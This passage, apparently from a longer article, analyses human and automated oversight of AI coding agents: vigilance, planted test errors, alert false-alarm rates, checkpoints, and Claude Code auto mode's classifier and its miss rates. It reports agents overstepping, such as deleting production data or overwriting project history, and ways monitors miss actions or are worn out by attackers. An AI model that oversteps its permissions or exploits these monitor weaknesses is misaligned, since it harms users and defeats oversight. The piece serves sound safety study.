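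This assumes that the supervisor faces consequences for missing a planted error. If they know that most of the apparent dangers are fake, and nothing happens when they let one through, the planted errors no longer count in the calculation and the ratio goes back to 999. It also assumes that supervisors realise signals have become more common. In a thesis on industrial inspection, Embrey (1976) reports that people adjust their criterion to a new defect rate only if they get feedback or advance warning. A company that planted errors in secret could therefore measure its supervisors' detection without improving it.

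Even measuring how well someone detects problems is slow. Airports need to show each screener about 100 fictional threats before they can reliably measure that person's performance. A supervisor who answers one prompt a minute, with 2 percent of the prompts planted, would take more than 80 hours to see 100 planted ones.

Planted errors can also confuse a real run. The planted command must never execute, so the software has to change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's tester experiment. Once the supervisor has answered, it has to show the real prompt. If the software passed the refusal on to the agent, the agent would abandon a harmless step and look for another way to do it. The log has to mark the command as fake, or someone who reviews the run later may think the agent tried to delete a database. Telling the supervisor immediately after each answer that the command was planted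 would prevent most of this confusion.

The effect on trust is harder to manage. A supervisor who doesn't know about the planted errors may blame the agent and start refusing good work. One who does know may mistake a genuine danger for another test and approve it to save time. Refusing should therefore be the right response to both planted and genuine dangers, and supervisors should face no penalty for stopping a genuine action that looked planted. The planted commands also need to be realistic. Some of the fictional images used at airports look artificial, and a supervisor who learned to recognise planted commands by their style would be practising the wrong skill.

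### Alerts and false alarms

An alert marks an action as suspicious, so the supervisor can look closely at it and less closely at the rest. Its value depends on how often it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the two stages of the automated check in Claude Code. The quick first stage flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage, the check flags 0.4 percent of harmless actions but misses 17 percent of dangerous ones.

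Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and that the software sends everything it flags to a person:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 of 10 | 8.3 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The first stage alone finds one more dangerous action but raises about 800 more false alarms. People tend to stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A supervisor who properly checked only half of the longer list would find fewer than five of the dangerous actions, whereas one who checked all of the shorter list carefully would find eight.

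*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a model of a reviewer who tires a little with every request. It argues that software that sends 500 of a coding agent's actions to a person each day can be less safe than software that sends five. In the model, the safest policy doesn't send the reviewer every action. The scored actions are real but the reviewer is simulated, so the model doesn't establish how many requests are too many for an actual person.

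A supervisor also needs to know what a flagged action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision; some reports belong to both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevented damage. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, though they warn that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier.

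### Going back to manual work

In the flight-simulator experiments on complacency, people often missed automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short return to manual work would help. Participants did much the same tasks as in the earlier experiments, over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the monitoring task manually for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

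*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects early accounts of this research, including a version with 18 nonpilots. In the first 40 minutes, all groups detected about 35 percent of the automation's failures. After the manual period, the two groups that had the chance to take over averaged about 62 percent. At first they detected about twice as many failures as the control group, but the gap narrowed over the remaining blocks.

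The two ways of deciding who took over worked about equally well, which isn't surprising. People in the second group did the manual work only if they fell short of a 57 percent standard, and the average was 35 percent, so most of them probably did it. Experienced pilots started at a higher level and also improved. In a further experiment, people who took over twice, once in the second session and once in the third, kept more of the benefit.

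Frequent switching may do harm. In a separate experiment, either the participant or the computer could turn on automation for two minutes at a time to keep a target centred, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have switched more. *Teaming With Technology*, a review of adaptive automation, also notes that switching triggered by poor performance sometimes raised workload and fatigue.

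The ten minutes of manual work both gave people practice at finding faults without help and broke up their routine, but it didn't give them a rest. Detection had been low throughout the first 40 minutes, so the benefit looks more like relief from complacency than from a vigilance decrement.

The right kind of manual work for an agent's supervisor depends on what the software has taken over. If the agent writes the code, the supervisor could write one part of it, which would refresh their knowledge of the project. If an automated check screens the agent's commands, the supervisor could judge every command for ten minutes without seeing the check's verdicts, while the check still blocks any command it classifies as dangerous. Comparing the supervisor's decisions with the check's would also show how well the supervisor can still screen commands. No published study seems to have tested either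 approach with people supervising agents.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions during a run with one large decision at the start. In Claude Code's plan mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can change the plan, tell the agent to keep planning, or approve it and choose whether to review each later edit. This timing suits human attention because the user decides before a long watch begins.

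A plan doesn't list every command, though. A sensible step like "Remove the old payment library" may still lead the agent to delete a folder that another program needs. The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had seen agents do more than they were asked to without breaking any permission rule.

Checkpoints, where the agent stops for review at set stages, cover part of this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes major agent platforms converging on a similar design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information and continues only after a recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to confirm an action or return control so that the person can change the details or add missing context. Supplying details or context takes more thought than clicking "yes", so the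 mindlessness theory predicts that it would help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends adding friction at strategic points.

If errors happen at random times, an agent with hourly checkpoints builds on each error for half an hour on average before the supervisor can catch it. Checkpoints every ten minutes cut this to five minutes but require six times as many decisions. In batched review, the supervisor judges accumulated changes together, often at the end of the run. Like other reviews of finished work, this should protect against a vigilance decrement, but one careless approval accepts the whole batch, and the review comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

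A summary can also mislead the reviewer. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind researchers anticipate that some attacks on agents will deliberately wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Another option is to prompt only for irreversible actions. Suppose the one dangerous action in 1,000 is among 50 that can't be undone. If the software prompts the supervisor only for those 50, the prevalence rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, about the same increase as from 19 planted errors. The supervisor also has 950 fewer prompts to answer and no fake ones. But the 50 are hard to identify. Software could easily misclassify the setup script, and an email to the wrong customer is irreversible even though it deletes nothing.

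### How auto mode screens actions

Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code on most plans, asks the user to approve very few actions. According to Anthropic, it lets Claude read and search files without approval because doing so changes nothing. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, since the user can review the edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them.

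The classifier's first stage gives an immediate yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and pages it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and prevents instructions planted on a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

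When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if there is no interface for asking a user. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for particular actions, even in auto mode.

The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

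Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

### Harm in real sessions

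Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

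These sessions weren't randomly assigned to an approval method, and people have good reasons to choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live cloud systems and checks each step by hand. Mistakes in such sessions are more likely to be severe, so manual approval could look worse even if both methods gave equal protection.

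Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. If blocked actions led the safety systems to flag many harmless auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions containing harm would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group.

The length of the runs, however, may bias the comparison against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, each session had more chances to go wrong, and counting harm per session understates auto mode's advantage. The figures are consistent with the tester experiment, but they don't establish how much of the difference auto mode caused.

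### Using a person and a check together

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, using both a person and an automated check would have been only slightly safer than using the check alone. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, rather than six.

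In ordinary work, these few extra catches would take a lot of reviewing. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check stops 89 percent of the dangerous ones, and supervisors catch about 5 percent of the dangerous ones it misses, as the testers did. Supervisors would have to judge about 175,000 actions for each additional danger they caught. At eight seconds per decision, the average in Yan's study, that would take roughly 390 hours. If supervisors in the experiment had been attentive enough to catch half of the dangerous commands that the check missed, they and the check together would have caught 995 out of 1,053, or 94 percent.

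It matters even more whether the person or the check has the final say when they disagree. If the testers could have overruled the check, they would have let through 800 of the commands it blocked, leaving only 137 stopped. Claude Code's return to manual approval carries some of this risk, because the person takes over just after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the check blocked as dangerous. Unlike the testers, this person has had some warning. The prompt could make the warning clearer by listing what the check had blocked and why.

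Automated checks can also fail. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found many more misses than Anthropic had reported. Model-based monitors also miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts. In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may share some misunderstandings about what is safe. People who know a check is running also have a reason to read less carefully.

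### What remains for the person

Some engineers use auto mode for most of their work but keep certain decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes one at the self-driving company Nuro who approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Many of these decisions depend on what the user wants and who else would be affected, and the classifier's mistakes about consent suggest that it is weakest at judging those questions.

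People might read prompts more carefully if they saw fewer, because they would have more time for each and be less likely to form a habit of approving them. But a supervisor who has spent two hours on other work may have forgotten what the agent was doing, and may assume the check has already dealt with anything serious.

In Yan's study, one group judged every action, while another group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The people who set rules received an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who judged every action, but they blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, compared with about 60 percent. In another group, with automated review by a model, about 54 percent was blocked.

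Most of the rules only postponed the decision, since people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted. The rarity of overreach can't explain these approvals. The rules left out some routine actions, so overreach made up 7 of the 13 actions they covered, compared with 7 of all 18. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting rules. The designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause, and its short sessions can't show what would happen over a long run. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people will read prompts more carefully simply because there are fewer of them.

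Which actions reach the supervisor may matter more than how many do. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a check silently blocks 89 percent of the dangerous ones. Only about one in 9,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. Supervising those is harder than before, because the best-case evidence ratio rises from 999 to about 9,000. If the check instead sends the supervisor the actions it flags, about one in six is dangerous, based on the error rates for both stages, and the ratio falls to about five.

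The supervisor would then be judging doubtful cases more than keeping watch. But this arrangement gives up automatic blocking, so it would be safer only if people refused far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. A company could keep automatic blocking for the clearest dangers and send people only the cases where the check is unsure. Someone would still need to review a random sample of the actions the check allowed, because the supervisor would never see any dangerous ones it missed.
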